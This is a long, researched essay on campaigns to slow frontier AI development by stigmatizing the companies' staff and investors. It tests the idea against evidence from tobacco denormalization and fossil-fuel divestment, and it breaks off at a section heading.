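# Stigmatizing frontier AI development to slow it down

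## What the strategy claims and who proposes it

Stigmatizing frontier AI development is a proposed way to slow the building of very capable AI by making the work disreputable. Its advocates want researchers to feel ashamed of taking jobs at the companies building it, and investors to feel uneasy about funding them. They reason that if enough people stay away, the companies will run short of skilled staff and money, and progress will slow even where no law requires it. Some advocates also expect laws to follow once the public sees the work as wrong.

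The strategy targets frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. A general model can write software, draft a contract and hold a conversation, while a narrow system does one job, such as driving a car. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence, or ASI, would go beyond AGI and far surpass every human.

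People who want to slow the companies mainly fear that a superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. Engineers train these models on vast amounts of text instead of programming their behavior directly, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by examining the finished network. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller (2025) put the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50%. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60% in a 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Many people worry more about mass unemployment than about extinction.

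Some of the concern comes from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that in 2026 staff and leaders of the main Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed the request. So some of the people who would bear the stigma want to be able to slow down, as do some of those who would impose it.

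Stigma is moral disapproval of people for what they do or belong to, which makes them lose respect, companionship or opportunities. A taboo, such as the one against incest, is much stronger, a prohibition so widely shared that people hardly consider the act. Social license is the public's informal acceptance of an industry, without which permits, customers and political support become harder to get. An industry can lose its social license in the towns where it wants to build while its engineers' friends still admire them, so hostile opinion polls do not by themselves show that stigma has affected anyone's career.

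### Miller's forecast of a backlash

Geoffrey Miller set out the theory at length in May 2023, in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on the probability that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043. According to Shapira's *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, Miller is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico who wrote early papers on neural networks before studying human mating. The date AGI arrives depends on how hard the technical problem is and on how much talent, money and hardware go into solving it. Miller wrote that forecasters debate the difficulty but assume the resources will keep growing. He challenged that assumption, which is behind most such forecasts, because he thought public anger could cut off the resources.

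Campaigners could build that anger on an existing fear of artificial minds, which people have learned from generations of fiction, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*. A trigger only has to connect that fear to something in the news. Miller put unemployment first. Language models were advancing faster than robots, so he expected lawyers, accountants and programmers to lose work before bricklayers did. Such people are educated and politically active, and they pick up new moral causes quickly online. Out of work, with some savings and with children whose prospects had also worsened, they would have time and motive to organize. He expected this within 5 to 20 years.

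Miller expected sexual uses of AI to be another trigger. Deepfake pornography, erotic chatbots with the voice of a neighbor or former partner, and sex robots would disgust both Christian conservatives and feminists, and the public might come to see the makers as traders in digital slaves. He expected violence to be a trigger too, such as hackers causing pile-ups with self-driving cars or terrorists attacking public events with drones. The industry would disown each incident, but Miller thought people would notice that AI lets someone do harm from far away and long after giving the order. He also listed many lesser harms, including gambling and new addictive drugs.

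Hardly any of this concerns superintelligence. Miller's whole forecast depends on anger over narrow systems spreading to the companies building general ones.

He then named four chokepoints where the anger could starve AI research.

- **Talent.** Moral stigma, as he described it, does far more than take the shine off a career. People come to see the career as evil and those in it as tainted. Friends drop them, partners leave, landlords turn them away. AI researchers have skills that other employers want, so they could move to cybersecurity or gaming and escape all this.
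- **Funding.** Investors who screen companies on environmental, social and governance grounds could add AI to the list of things they avoid, next to tobacco and weapons. Miller also pointed to family offices, the firms that manage a rich family's money across generations, whose clients have reason to care whether their grandchildren survive. Disgust works by contagion, so a small AI unit could taint a huge parent company. Its share price would fall until it closed or sold the unit.
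- **Suppliers.** The taint would also pass back to anyone selling the companies chips, cloud computing, legal advice or banking, and even to their caterers.
- **Law.** Governments find it easier to ban what the public already condemns. Miller cited chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s, and for the reverse case cannabis, whose prohibition in the United States weakened as the stigma faded.

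His claim about talent can be tested against employers' hiring records. He expected most AI researchers to leave once the public turned on them, because they are unused to hostility and accustomed to high status, high pay and being thought cool. Researchers in fields such as behavior genetics have lived with hostility for decades, he wrote, and those who remain are the disagreeable and emotionally steady ones who can stand it. But if stigma selected for such people in behavior genetics, it would presumably do the same in AI, and the people left building the most powerful systems would be those who care least what others think.

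Miller held that informal stigma has to come before effective regulation. He thought worldwide regulation of AI was "probably impossible" without worldwide moral condemnation, because bad actors will always try to evade a rule that their neighbors do not believe in. Where the belief is widespread, friends and colleagues watch for violations and report them. Prosecutors might not need new statutes, since they could charge AGI researchers under existing laws against reckless endangerment.

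Miller was forecasting a backlash, and he wrote that he took no position on whether it would be good or bad. He offered scenarios and analogies but did not estimate how many researchers would leave at a given level of disapproval. The scenes of parents disowning their children describe extreme disapproval.

### From forecast to campaign

Miller later dropped his neutrality in the exchange *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed*. A reader of the essay named nuclear power and some genetic engineering as technologies that had plausibly been slowed, but suspected that AI's short-term benefits would be too great for a backlash to produce coordinated action against it. Miller answered that left-wing activists had badly slowed research on intelligence and sex differences by keeping students, grants and journal space away from it. He disliked that result, but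 thought the same methods would do more good against AI.

By 2024 Miller was recommending them outright. That July, Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, asked 80,000 Hours, a well-known careers service, to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies. The service grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many AI safety researchers came from. Miller replied in support, writing that effective altruists had tried for a decade to influence AI companies from the inside and had failed. He thought regulation was probably too slow, so the remaining option was stigma, which could cut the industry's funding and recruitment and make the work embarrassing.

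In September 2025 Miller told an audience of American conservatives in Washington that he wanted "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI", alongside strict laws and treaties. In comments on the forum LessWrong the same month, he also condemned people who fund, lobby for or defend the industry, and the safety researchers it employs, whose work he regards as public relations. He argued that if someone claims a group of people is endangering every child on earth but declines to condemn them, listeners will conclude that the danger is not real. He also wanted those condemned to be able to redeem themselves by quitting, telling the public what they had seen and joining the opposition.

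Miller has consistently insisted that stigma is not violence and that violence would discredit the cause. PauseAI condemned a 2026 attack on the house of an AI company's chief executive, along with "all forms of violence", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Miller's call to stigmatize "anyone associated with building AGI/ASI" was too broad. He said that many people associated with AI deserve no condemnation at all, and that the first job was to give people an accurate understanding of the risks, including which ones are real. Miller asked whether 8 billion well-informed people were then supposed to wait for the next election. He argued that stigma could work immediately, and that critics could take away AI developers' prestige, though not their salaries or shares.

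Habryka's reply gives the narrower version of the strategy, which would direct stigma, regulation and financial pressure at the people responsible for frontier development. It would spare people who build self-driving cars and people who work on stopping dangerous AI, although the latter are loosely "associated" with it. Miller said he largely agreed, and wished there were better words for separating the two halves of the industry. Safety researchers at frontier companies remain the hardest group to classify. Miller considers a safety researcher employed by Anthropic plainly guilty, but Habryka's test could count that person as responsible or not.

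### Elmore's case against taking the jobs

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told readers who work at frontier AI companies to quit. She trained as an evolutionary biologist and came to AI through effective altruism. Her organization seeks an international treaty to pause frontier development.

She grants that the jobs once made sense. In 2016 she favored placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, because the company was small and its culture could still be influenced. She argues that this chance was gone once ChatGPT had shown how valuable the product was and the race had begun. In her view, one new employee cannot steer a company of a thousand that has investors to satisfy, and the company will change the employee instead. OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams over the next two years convinced her that management considered them expendable.

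Elmore thinks the greater harm falls outside the companies. People who work there sign confidentiality agreements, and people who hope to work there, or whose friends do, keep quiet. When a reader asked what would happen if all the effective altruists left at once, Elmore answered that "almost nothing would change at the labs", while the movement outside would become clearer and more effective. Miller wants departures to deprive the companies of staff, but Elmore doesn't expect the departure of safety staff to have that effect. She wants them to be able to speak freely.

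In that discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt disputed her premise about voices. He replied that a job at a frontier AI company can give someone a better platform, since outsiders take an insider's warning more seriously, and that people seeking jobs in AI policy seemed to him to be under more pressure to keep quiet. Another reader's reasons to stay included influence on colleagues and the chance to alert governments. A third thought it odd that companies would pay so much to people who contribute nothing. One reply was that safety staff may do little for safety but still help make a product that sells. If true, this means that their leaving would hurt the companies.

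Elmore also practices what she recommends. In her 2025 farewell to the effective altruists' forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who works for an AI company or attend parties where she had to be nice to them, though she would help anyone who wanted to leave. That November, when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic in a long and troubled post, she commented "Sellout", as the interviewer recalls in *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Carlsmith had written that companies like Anthropic might well destroy humanity's future, and contempt from former allies carries more weight with someone who thinks that than contempt from a stranger would.

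### The links in the theory

For stigma to slow AI by driving people and money away, six things have to happen. Disapproval has to spread, and it has to reach the people AI development depends on. Those people have to leave or decline to join, and companies have to fail to replace them. Progress has to slow as a result, and rivals must not fill the gap.

Disapproval of AI seems to be becoming moral. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello has shown attitudes shifting from preference to a judgment of good and evil, according to her colleague Michael Inzlicht. People who think a product is wrong, rather than just disliking it, want others to avoid it too. But this disapproval could still end up confined to one political side. Miller told his conservative audience that AI developers are mostly "liberal Bay Area atheists", and Kaj Sotala, a reader otherwise sympathetic to outreach on the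 right, warned that liberals might start to favor AI because conservatives hated it. Miller replied that he was tailoring his message to each audience, but a speech published online reaches both.

How much disapproval affects AI researchers depends on whose opinion they value. One participant in the exchange with Habryka pointed out that AI developers mostly socialize with other AI developers and like-minded enthusiasts, who would not shun them, and suggested boycotting the companies' products instead. Miller considered a boycott of Google or Microsoft impractical. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, told Miller's side that the tactic would not work and that comparisons with Nazis only made conversation less appealing. This is only one person's reaction, and the researcher has a stake in the matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, gave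 a contrary account in June 2025 in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts. He wrote that the companies had made it "cool to race forward" and that status and peer pressure strongly affect even people who believe themselves immune, which suggests that making the work less prestigious would deter some of them.

Prestige is only part of what frontier AI companies offer their employees, though. The careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* also lists high pay and the chance to reduce risks from AI, and concludes that "it's complicated". Companies can respond to stigma by paying the extra money that people require to take a disreputable job. One reader told Miller that pornography proves mild stigma does little to stop a profitable activity, and argued that only a stigma nearly as strong as the incest taboo would hinder AI. Miller replied that a few people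 with cameras can make pornography, while frontier AI needs large sums of capital, skilled teams and access to cloud computing, all of which depend on institutions that worry about their reputations. This is a fair reply for investors and suppliers, but it does less to explain why a well-paid engineer would resign.

The effect can shrink quickly if the next candidate can do the work of someone who leaves or declines. For example, if stigma leads one candidate in five to refuse, and companies fill three of every four of those places with someone just as good, they lose only one place in twenty. But companies can't find a match for a handful of scientists, so it matters a great deal whether stigma deters them or the many other capable engineers.

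Even a real loss of staff might not slow progress much. Clark reported a 2026 statement whose signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. To the extent that AI systems do the research, a shortage of human researchers matters less. The talent chokepoint, which Miller's essay relies on most, would then weaken every year, though money and chips would still be constraints.

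Finally, there are rivals, which may be other American companies or foreign ones. A reader warned Miller that stigma would leave the decisions to people who are content to work in secret. Miller answered the objection that China would simply build superintelligence first by saying that the two countries are racing off a cliff and neither gains by going over first. Once both governments see this, neither has a reason to cheat. The argument holds if they do see it, but shaming engineers in San Francisco does nothing by itself to persuade officials in Beijing, which is why Miller's forecast required the backlash to be global.

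### Acting on people or acting through law

In these links, stigma acts directly on individual researchers and investors. It can also make laws possible, if voters come to think frontier AI development is wrong and legislators respond by limiting it. This can work even if the engineers feel no shame. A legal limit on training applies equally to a researcher who quits and to the replacement, and it applies to investors who don't care what anyone thinks of them. But campaigners have to win over a majority, outlast the industry's lobbyists and get the law enforced, and rivals abroad remain a problem unless other countries agree to limits too.

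Campaigners who hope to empty the companies will focus on current staff and people about to join, while those who want a statute need the general public and have less reason to quarrel with individual staff. Miller wants both, but in 2025 he emphasized direct pressure because he thought legislation would come too late. Elmore has shifted toward legislation. She told Shapira in 2026 that she had expected PauseAI US mainly to protest at the companies' offices, but that it now concentrates on putting constituents in touch with their elected representatives. She had moved from San Francisco to Washington for that purpose, though she continued to name and criticize people who take jobs at the companies.

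Elmore and Cotton-Barratt disagree about whether the legal route can succeed. He thinks a pause would be harder to achieve than any past nonproliferation treaty because AI has enormous economic as well as military value. He doesn't expect one without a broad scientific consensus, public alarm about AI's effects on daily life, or much better tools for reasoning and coordination. Elmore replied that countries have made such treaties before, whereas nobody has solved the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe.

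## Tobacco: what disrepute did to hiring, investment and sales

Miller's essay mentions that ethical investors already avoid tobacco. Cigarette makers are still very profitable, but they have had a bad reputation for about sixty years, long enough for economists to estimate how much it raises the salaries they pay and lowers their share prices.

### How the industry lost its standing

Early European physicians thought tobacco might be a medicine, and for some four centuries smoking carried little moral stigma. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) dates the change to the mid-1960s. Studies on the dangers of smoking began in 1930, and the American Cancer Society was warning about them by 1947, but most Americans didn't know smoking was linked to cancer until *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton" in 1952. The industry responded with marketing and its own research, which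 delayed the shift in public opinion for another decade. In 1964 a committee under the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and a year later Congress required a warning on every pack.

By the late 1990s, whistleblowers and secret internal documents had shown that tobacco executives knew of harms they disputed in public. Congress held hearings, the Justice Department brought a civil racketeering suit, and the companies agreed to compensate 46 states for the cost of treating sick smokers, as *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* recounts. In 1999 Philip Morris, the industry leader, began advertising its gifts to the arts and to homeless people. In its confidential plans, the company stated that it aimed to improve public attitudes toward "the company and the people who work for it", so management evidently thought the stigma extended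 to its staff.

By then, health campaigners had adopted a strategy they called denormalization, which covers any measure meant to make smoking seem abnormal, such as bans on indoor smoking and advertising. According to *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, the strategy also aimed from the start to delegitimize the industry. The best-known American example is the "truth" campaign, whose television ads told teenagers that tobacco companies were manipulating them.

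Florida ran the first version of the campaign from 1998 on a budget of $78 million. Legislators cut the budget in steps to $1 million by 2003, which let researchers see what happened when the ads stopped. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* drew on six telephone surveys, each of a new sample of 1,800 Floridians aged 12 to 17, and found that smoking rose among those 16 and older after the campaign ended. Surveys in a single state can't rule out other causes, such as a change in cigarette prices, but the timing is consistent with the end of the campaign causing the rise.

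*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed young people nationwide over time. Those who remembered the "truth" ads came to agree more with antismoking beliefs and were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the industry's rival campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", were no less likely to start, and they became more inclined to smoke soon. Teenagers who already disliked smoking may have remembered the "truth" ads better, which would make the ads look more effective than they were. One of the researchers also worked for the foundation that ran the campaign. The benefit may also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no sign that seeing such ads in the last year of high school made people less likely to have taken up smoking by 19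 or 20.

All of this concerns customers. Miller's theory is about employees and investors, and for them the evidence comes from economics.

### What a bad name adds to the payroll

In 1776, Adam Smith attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of opera singers and dancers to the discredit of performing for money. He predicted that if the prejudice ever faded, more people would enter these professions and the pay would fall.

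The economist Robert Frank tried to measure the pay premium for disreputable work by asking Cornell seniors to choose between two jobs writing advertisements, with the same pay and conditions. One was for an American Cancer Society campaign against teenage smoking, and the other was for a tobacco industry campaign to encourage it. Frank writes in *The Incalculable Value of Finding a Job You Love* that almost 90% chose the Cancer Society, and that on average they wanted over 80% more pay to switch.

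The students lost nothing by naming a high figure. Even if they all meant it, a tobacco company would not have to pay 80% more, because it can fill its vacancies with the people who mind least rather than the average student.

A made-up example shows how much this helps an employer. Suppose 1,000 candidates, ranked by skill, compete for 100 posts. Without stigma, the company hires the top 100, whose average rank is about 50. If half of all candidates refuse at random, it has to hire from about the top 200, and the average rank slips to about 100. If raising the offer by 20% then cuts refusals to one in five, the company hires from the top 125.

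| Candidates who refuse | Company hires from | Average rank of hires | Average skill (standard deviations above the mean candidate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top 100 | About 50 | 1.75 |
| Half | Top 200 | About 100 | 1.40 |
| One in five, after the raise | Top 125 | About 63 | 1.65 |

If skill follows a bell curve, as the last column assumes, the raise recovers about 70% of the lost skill. At a normal salary of $200,000, the raise costs $4 million a year. About 62 of the 100 hires would have come for the old salary, so the company is in effect paying over $100,000 extra a year for each of the other 38. That expense would matter to a struggling firm but very little to a highly profitable one.

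Stigma does an employer the most damage when the best candidates are also the most reluctant, or when few people can do the job. If all of the top 100 candidates refuse, the company hires those ranked 101 to 200, and the average rank of its hires falls to about 150. If only 150 people are qualified for the 100 posts and half of them refuse, the company has to raise pay or leave 25 posts empty.

The premium in actual wages appears to be well below what Frank's students demanded. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with wages from the national labor survey for 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics, they found wages 7 to 15% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, depending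 on which industries they included and who did the rating. An industry at the far end of the scale would pay a larger premium. In the United States, Benedict and McClough (2006) found a similar pattern among business economists, who earned less in the sectors that students had rated most morally satisfying.

Such comparisons miss many differences between industries, so Schneider and colleagues also set up a laboratory job market in which participants competed for work as advisers to a client. In one version the job was to give honest advice. In the other it was to recommend the one option out of ten that cost the client money and reduced a donation to UNICEF for treating children with malaria. The dishonest job paid more and, unlike the honest one, attracted people who had shown in an earlier game that they would lie for money at others' expense.

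A second experiment fixed the number of jobs, so that refusing a harmful job could not prevent any harm, but someone who accepted it could give up some pay to reduce the harm. Scrupulous participants still tended to refuse. They seem to have cared more about avoiding harmful work than about reducing the harm, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that conscientious people will take disreputable jobs to improve them. Yet those who did take the harmful job chose to reduce the harm more often than workers in a beneficial job chose to add to the benefit. The experimenters had not expected this and could only suggest reasons.

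### Executives' pay

The most detailed figures on tobacco itself are for executive pay. *Social stigma and executive compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) examined 2,050 large US companies from 1992 to 2012. Executives of tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned $279,070 a year more than comparable executives elsewhere, or 24% of average pay. For tobacco alone, the difference was $642,860. These figures are in 1982–84 dollars, and the tobacco difference would be close to $1.5 million at 2012 prices.

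The comparison controls for a company's size, growth, profits, share performance, risk and lobbying, and for how well its board and large shareholders could restrain pay. It also controls for the executive's post, sex, tenure and estimated ability. Finance chiefs received a premium too, and their skills transfer easily between industries, so rare expertise in selling cigarettes is unlikely to explain the premium.

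Executives also seem to give up opportunities at other companies in return for the higher pay. Chief executives in the three industries held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards than those in other industries, and in tobacco 35% fewer. Among executives aged 50 or under who left, the odds of finding a new post within five years were 68% lower than for those leaving other companies. Novak and Bilinski report that none of the departing chief executives found a new post, but only 9% of those from other industries did, so a dozen departures could easily produce no new appointments by chance.

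It is harder to show that stigma causes the premium. Only 220 of the study's 82,625 yearly pay records come from tobacco, so they can't cover many companies. Novak and Bilinski found a larger tobacco premium in states that spend more on preventing smoking, and they treat that spending as a sign of local disapproval. Their test assumes that prevention spending barely affects cigarette sales, but the Florida surveys suggest it can affect them. Their better evidence is that the same executive at the same company was paid more in years when the company faced concerns over matters such as human rights or product safety. The premium was also smaller at tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies with a record of charity, so employers may be able to offset some of the stigma by giving to charity.

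Later studies have had mixed results. Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) also found higher pay in these three industries, and that it rises faster with company performance than in other industries. But *Are There Any Negative Career Consequences for Executives* reports no significant difference in executive pay and no lasting damage to careers. This contrasts sharply with the American results, so the premium may depend on the country.

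British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International both told shareholders in 2015 that their image made recruitment difficult, as Schneider and colleagues note. But neither ran out of workers, and Philip Morris International (2026) reports about 84,900 employees. People in the industry may not see their work as shameful. *Tobacco or Healthy Children* calls the industry immoral but says many of its workers probably see a thriving business that treats them well and benefits the community. Outsiders also disagree about people who work in the industry. In *A pilot qualitative study of New Zealand policymakers' knowledge*, one policymaker wondered how people could "bear to work" for tobacco companies, while a politician thought their employees were "like everybody else".

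### Who owns the shares, and what they earn

Investors call the shares of tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies sin stocks. If many people refuse to buy them, the price should fall, and whoever does buy earns a higher return because they get the same profits for less money. That raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors. For example, a company whose share price is 20% lower must issue 25% more shares to raise the same sum.

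Hong and Kacperczyk found much of this pattern in American data. Between 1980 and 2006, institutions held about 23% of the shares of sin companies, compared with 28% for similar companies in businesses such as food, soft drinks and hotels. The shortfall came from banks, insurers, pension funds and universities, which have to answer to the public. Mutual funds and independent advisers, including hedge funds, held sin shares in roughly the same proportion as other shares. From 1965 to 2006, sin stocks returned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than comparable stocks, or somewhat over 3% a year. Their prices were also about 15 to 20% lower relative to measures such as the value of the company's assets.

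In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), Blitz and Fabozzi challenged the explanation. They too found high returns, with sin stocks in the United States beating the return expected for their market risk by 0.47% a month from 1963 to 2016. Their sample included weapons makers and left out gambling. But economists had meanwhile learned that shares tend to do well in any company that is very profitable or that expands its assets slowly. Cigarette makers have both traits, since smokers keep buying when prices go up and the companies have few ways to grow (Robeco, *Research reveals why sin stocks outperform*, 2017). Once Blitz and Fabozzi allowed for these traits, the extra return was no longer statistically significant in the United States, Europe or the world as a whole. In Japan, it had not been significant even before they did so.

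If they are right, shunning tobacco shares has not measurably raised the industry's cost of capital. Blitz works for Robeco, an asset manager, but the calculation uses public data that anyone can check. A more serious doubt is that stigma may be part of why cigarette makers grow slowly, in which case adjusting for slow growth removes some of the effect of stigma. The adjustment does not change the finding about ownership.

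That finding has held up in later research. Blitz and Swinkels (2021), in *Who owns tobacco stocks?*, found that pension funds and sovereign wealth funds held less tobacco stock than their other investments would suggest, while American and British asset managers held more. By the start of 2021, 160 investors with $11 trillion under management had signed a pledge to promote tobacco-free finance (Swedroe, 2021), but other investors own the shares they avoid.

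The stigma on tobacco grew a good deal between 1980 and 2006, but institutions did not shun sin stocks any more at the end than at the beginning. Hong and Kacperczyk found that, after adjusting for company size and other traits, institutions' ownership share was 6.6 percentage points lower in sin stocks than in other stocks in the early 1980s and 6.4 points lower in 2000–2006. A low share price hurts a company mainly when it needs to sell new shares, and a business with high margins and little room to expand seldom does. Sin companies also borrow more than others, which Hong and Kacperczyk think is because debt markets are less open to public view.

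### Taxes, bans and lawsuits

Smokers faced disapproval alongside much more direct pressures, such as taxes and smoke-free laws. Kenkel and Lovenheim calculate that state and federal taxes averaged $2.82 a pack in January 2020, almost 40% of the retail price. In Scotland, the share of adults who smoke fell from 28% in 2003 to 21% in 2016, alongside higher taxes, smoke-free laws, graphic warnings, plain packaging and media campaigns. *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation* describes these measures as working together with efforts to change social attitudes, and nobody knows how much each contributed to the seven-point fall.

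Campaigners often needed the state's help to persuade the public. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ordered American broadcasters to donate airtime for antismoking messages, to balance cigarette commercials. This gave campaigners more television time than they could have bought. The messages ran until 1970, and cigarette consumption per person fell for four years in a row, which Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco* describes as the first such decline since the cigarette appeared.

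The timing also counts against Miller's claim that informal stigma has to come before effective regulation. The official finding on cancer, the warning labels and the airtime rule all date from the 1960s, about thirty years before organized campaigns to denormalize smoking began. His claim fits the later indoor smoking bans better, because those depend on bystanders who object to smoke. Medical evidence seems to have prompted both disapproval and law, which then strengthened each other.

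Stigma had at least one effect on tobacco sellers without any law. *Understanding Community Norms Surrounding Tobacco Sales* mentions that the pharmacy chain CVS chose to stop selling tobacco. Americans could still buy cigarettes at any hour from many other shops.

Much of the stigma fell on smokers. Educated people quit first. In the early 1960s American college graduates smoked about as much as people who had not finished high school, but by the mid-1970s their smoking rate was nearly 10 percentage points lower, according to Berkeley Media Studies Group. In Scotland and elsewhere smoking is now most common in the poorest districts, so people who already had low social status bear most of the disapproval. Campaigners against AI companies could likewise end up shaming chatbot users, who are easier to find than the people who train the chatbots.

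The industry has adapted. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* cites market research showing that the number of cigarettes sold fell 20% between 2008 and 2018, and that cigarettes started becoming less profitable worldwide in 2008. Philip Morris International, the largest multinational tobacco company, responded with heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. Its smoke-free products, including these, brought in about 39% of its revenue in 2024, according to its *2024 Philip Morris Annual Report* (2025). In 2025 the company's sales and profits grew, and cigarette volumes across its international markets fell by only 1.1%.

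### How AI differs from cigarettes

Cigarettes mostly harm the people who smoke them. A smoker who gives in to social pressure and quits gets healthier and saves money, but someone who gives up an AI model loses a useful tool and is no safer from a superintelligence than before. Campaigners against frontier AI companies therefore can't expect customers to quit as smokers did, except where people think the product harms them directly.

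Tobacco's critics could also point to people who had died from smoking, yet 34 years passed between the first studies and the Surgeon General's report, and the industry disputed the evidence for much of that time. The catastrophe that Miller and Elmore fear from AI has not happened, and if it does, stigma will come too late. They have to rely on forecasts, or on lesser harms that people can already see.

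In other respects AI companies look more vulnerable to stigma than tobacco companies. The tobacco industry's defenders can say that smokers choose to smoke, but nobody has asked the public whether it accepts a risk of extinction from AI. Anyone who believes that risk is real has grounds to judge AI executives more harshly than tobacco executives were ever judged. AI companies also depend more on their staff. A cigarette maker can sell much the same product for decades, so slightly weaker recruits do little harm to its output, whereas a frontier AI company has to keep inventing and could be set back by losing a few exceptional researchers.

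## Fossil fuels: whether divestment raised the cost of capital

Most investors who shunned tobacco were following a health campaign aimed at smokers, whereas campaigners against coal, oil and gas companies went to investors first. They asked universities, churches and pension funds to divest, meaning to sell an industry's shares and bonds, or refuse to buy them, on moral grounds. Miller wants investors to treat AI companies the same way. Economists have studied fossil fuel divestment closely enough to estimate what it can cost a company.

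### From a few campuses to trillions in pledges

Students at a few American universities began asking their administrations to sell fossil fuel shares around 2010 and 2011. The idea became widely known in July 2012, when Bill McKibben, founder of the climate group 350.org, called in *Rolling Stone* for "moral outrage" against the industry. 350.org asked institutions to stop new investments immediately and sell existing ones within five years. By late 2013, 41 institutions had agreed, including 17 cities, 11 religious institutions and 6 colleges and universities, according to RenewEconomy's *Fossil fuel divestment spreading faster than apartheid campaign*. *The Economic Geography of Fossil Fuel Divestment* (Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues, 2019) put the total at about 1,027 institutions and $8.05 trillion by January 2019. By the end of 2023, the campaign's own database listed about 1,600 institutions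 with some $40 trillion.

Institutions have sold far less than these totals, which count everything they manage. American university endowments had only 2 to 3% of their assets in fossil fuel shares when the campaign began. If the institutions on the 2019 list had 2 to 5% in such shares, they could have sold $160 billion to $400 billion worth. Some of them had not decided to sell. Norway came first in the 2019 figures with $1.176 trillion, mainly because its central bank had recommended that the country's $1 trillion sovereign wealth fund divest from oil and gas.

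IR Impact's *Divestment campaign update* (2015) reports that Brett Fleishman, a senior analyst at 350.org, gave the campaign's primary aim as stigmatizing the fossil fuel industry and making restrictive laws politically easier to pass. Fleishman saw no evidence that the companies would change their practices by themselves. The organizers did not expect to bankrupt any companies, but selling shares was a public way to take away the industry's social license.

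### Direct and indirect effects

Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, distinguished two ways divestment could hurt a fossil fuel company. The direct effect is that investors withdraw money, which makes it harder for the company to sell shares or borrow. The indirect effect is that stigma can make everyone think less of the company's prospects, including investors who have no moral objection to it. The three Oxford researchers, whose study the environmental charity WWF-UK helped fund, expected the direct effect to be small and the indirect effect to be much more dangerous to the industry.

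University endowments and public pension funds, the investors most likely to divest, managed about $12 trillion. If all of them had fully divested from oil and gas, they would have sold $240 billion to $600 billion in shares and about half as much in debt. Earlier divestment campaigns fell far short of full participation. After three decades of the tobacco campaign, for example, only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely candidates had substantially divested.

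Ansar and colleagues did see two weak points, coal shares and bank lending. Coal companies are small and their shares trade less often than oil companies' shares, so sellers have more trouble finding buyers. Almost anyone can buy shares, but fewer institutions make loans, so campaigners who persuade a few large banks can close off a source of loans.

To illustrate the indirect effect, suppose investors expect a company to earn $100 million a year indefinitely and want a return of 8%, which makes the company worth $1.25 billion. A campaign then convinces them that there is a 10% chance of a carbon tax that would halve the company's profits. Expected profits fall to $95 million a year, so investors value the company 5% lower, at about $1.19 billion, whether or not they care about the climate.

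This depends on people expecting a law to pass. Ansar and colleagues write that campaigners won restrictive laws in almost every case they reviewed, from tobacco to the conflict in Darfur. But their own account of tobacco shows that regulation can also lead to divestment, which makes it hard to credit divestment with the laws. Several American public pension funds sold their tobacco shares in the mid-1990s partly because the Food and Drug Administration had moved in 1994 to regulate the industry more tightly, which made its profits uncertain.

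They also point out that the Russian oil company Rosneft pumped slightly more oil than ExxonMobil in 2013 but was worth $88 billion, against ExxonMobil's $407 billion. They suggest that stigma could lower ExxonMobil's valuation in the same way. But investors valued Rosneft less because they doubted that a company with weak corporate governance would turn its reserves into profits for them, so the comparison provides little evidence of how moral disapproval would affect a company's valuation.

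### What happens when someone sells a share

A company receives money for a share only when it issues the share. After that, investors trade it among themselves. When a university sells its ExxonMobil shares, ExxonMobil has as much cash as before, and another investor collects the dividends.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways the sale could still affect the company. The new owners could vote for better conduct, but they probably care less about the climate than the owners who sold in protest. The sale could also lower the share price and keep it low, which would raise the company's cost of capital.

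Investors who want an 8% return will pay $125 for a share that earns $10 a year. If so many people refuse to own the share that the rest demand 9%, the price falls to about $111. Managers who look after their shareholders will then build only projects that return at least 9%, and drop a pipeline that would have returned 8.5%. But if bargain hunters buy the share until it is back at $125, the pipeline is worth building again. So the price has to stay down for the company to change its plans.

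### How many investors have to refuse

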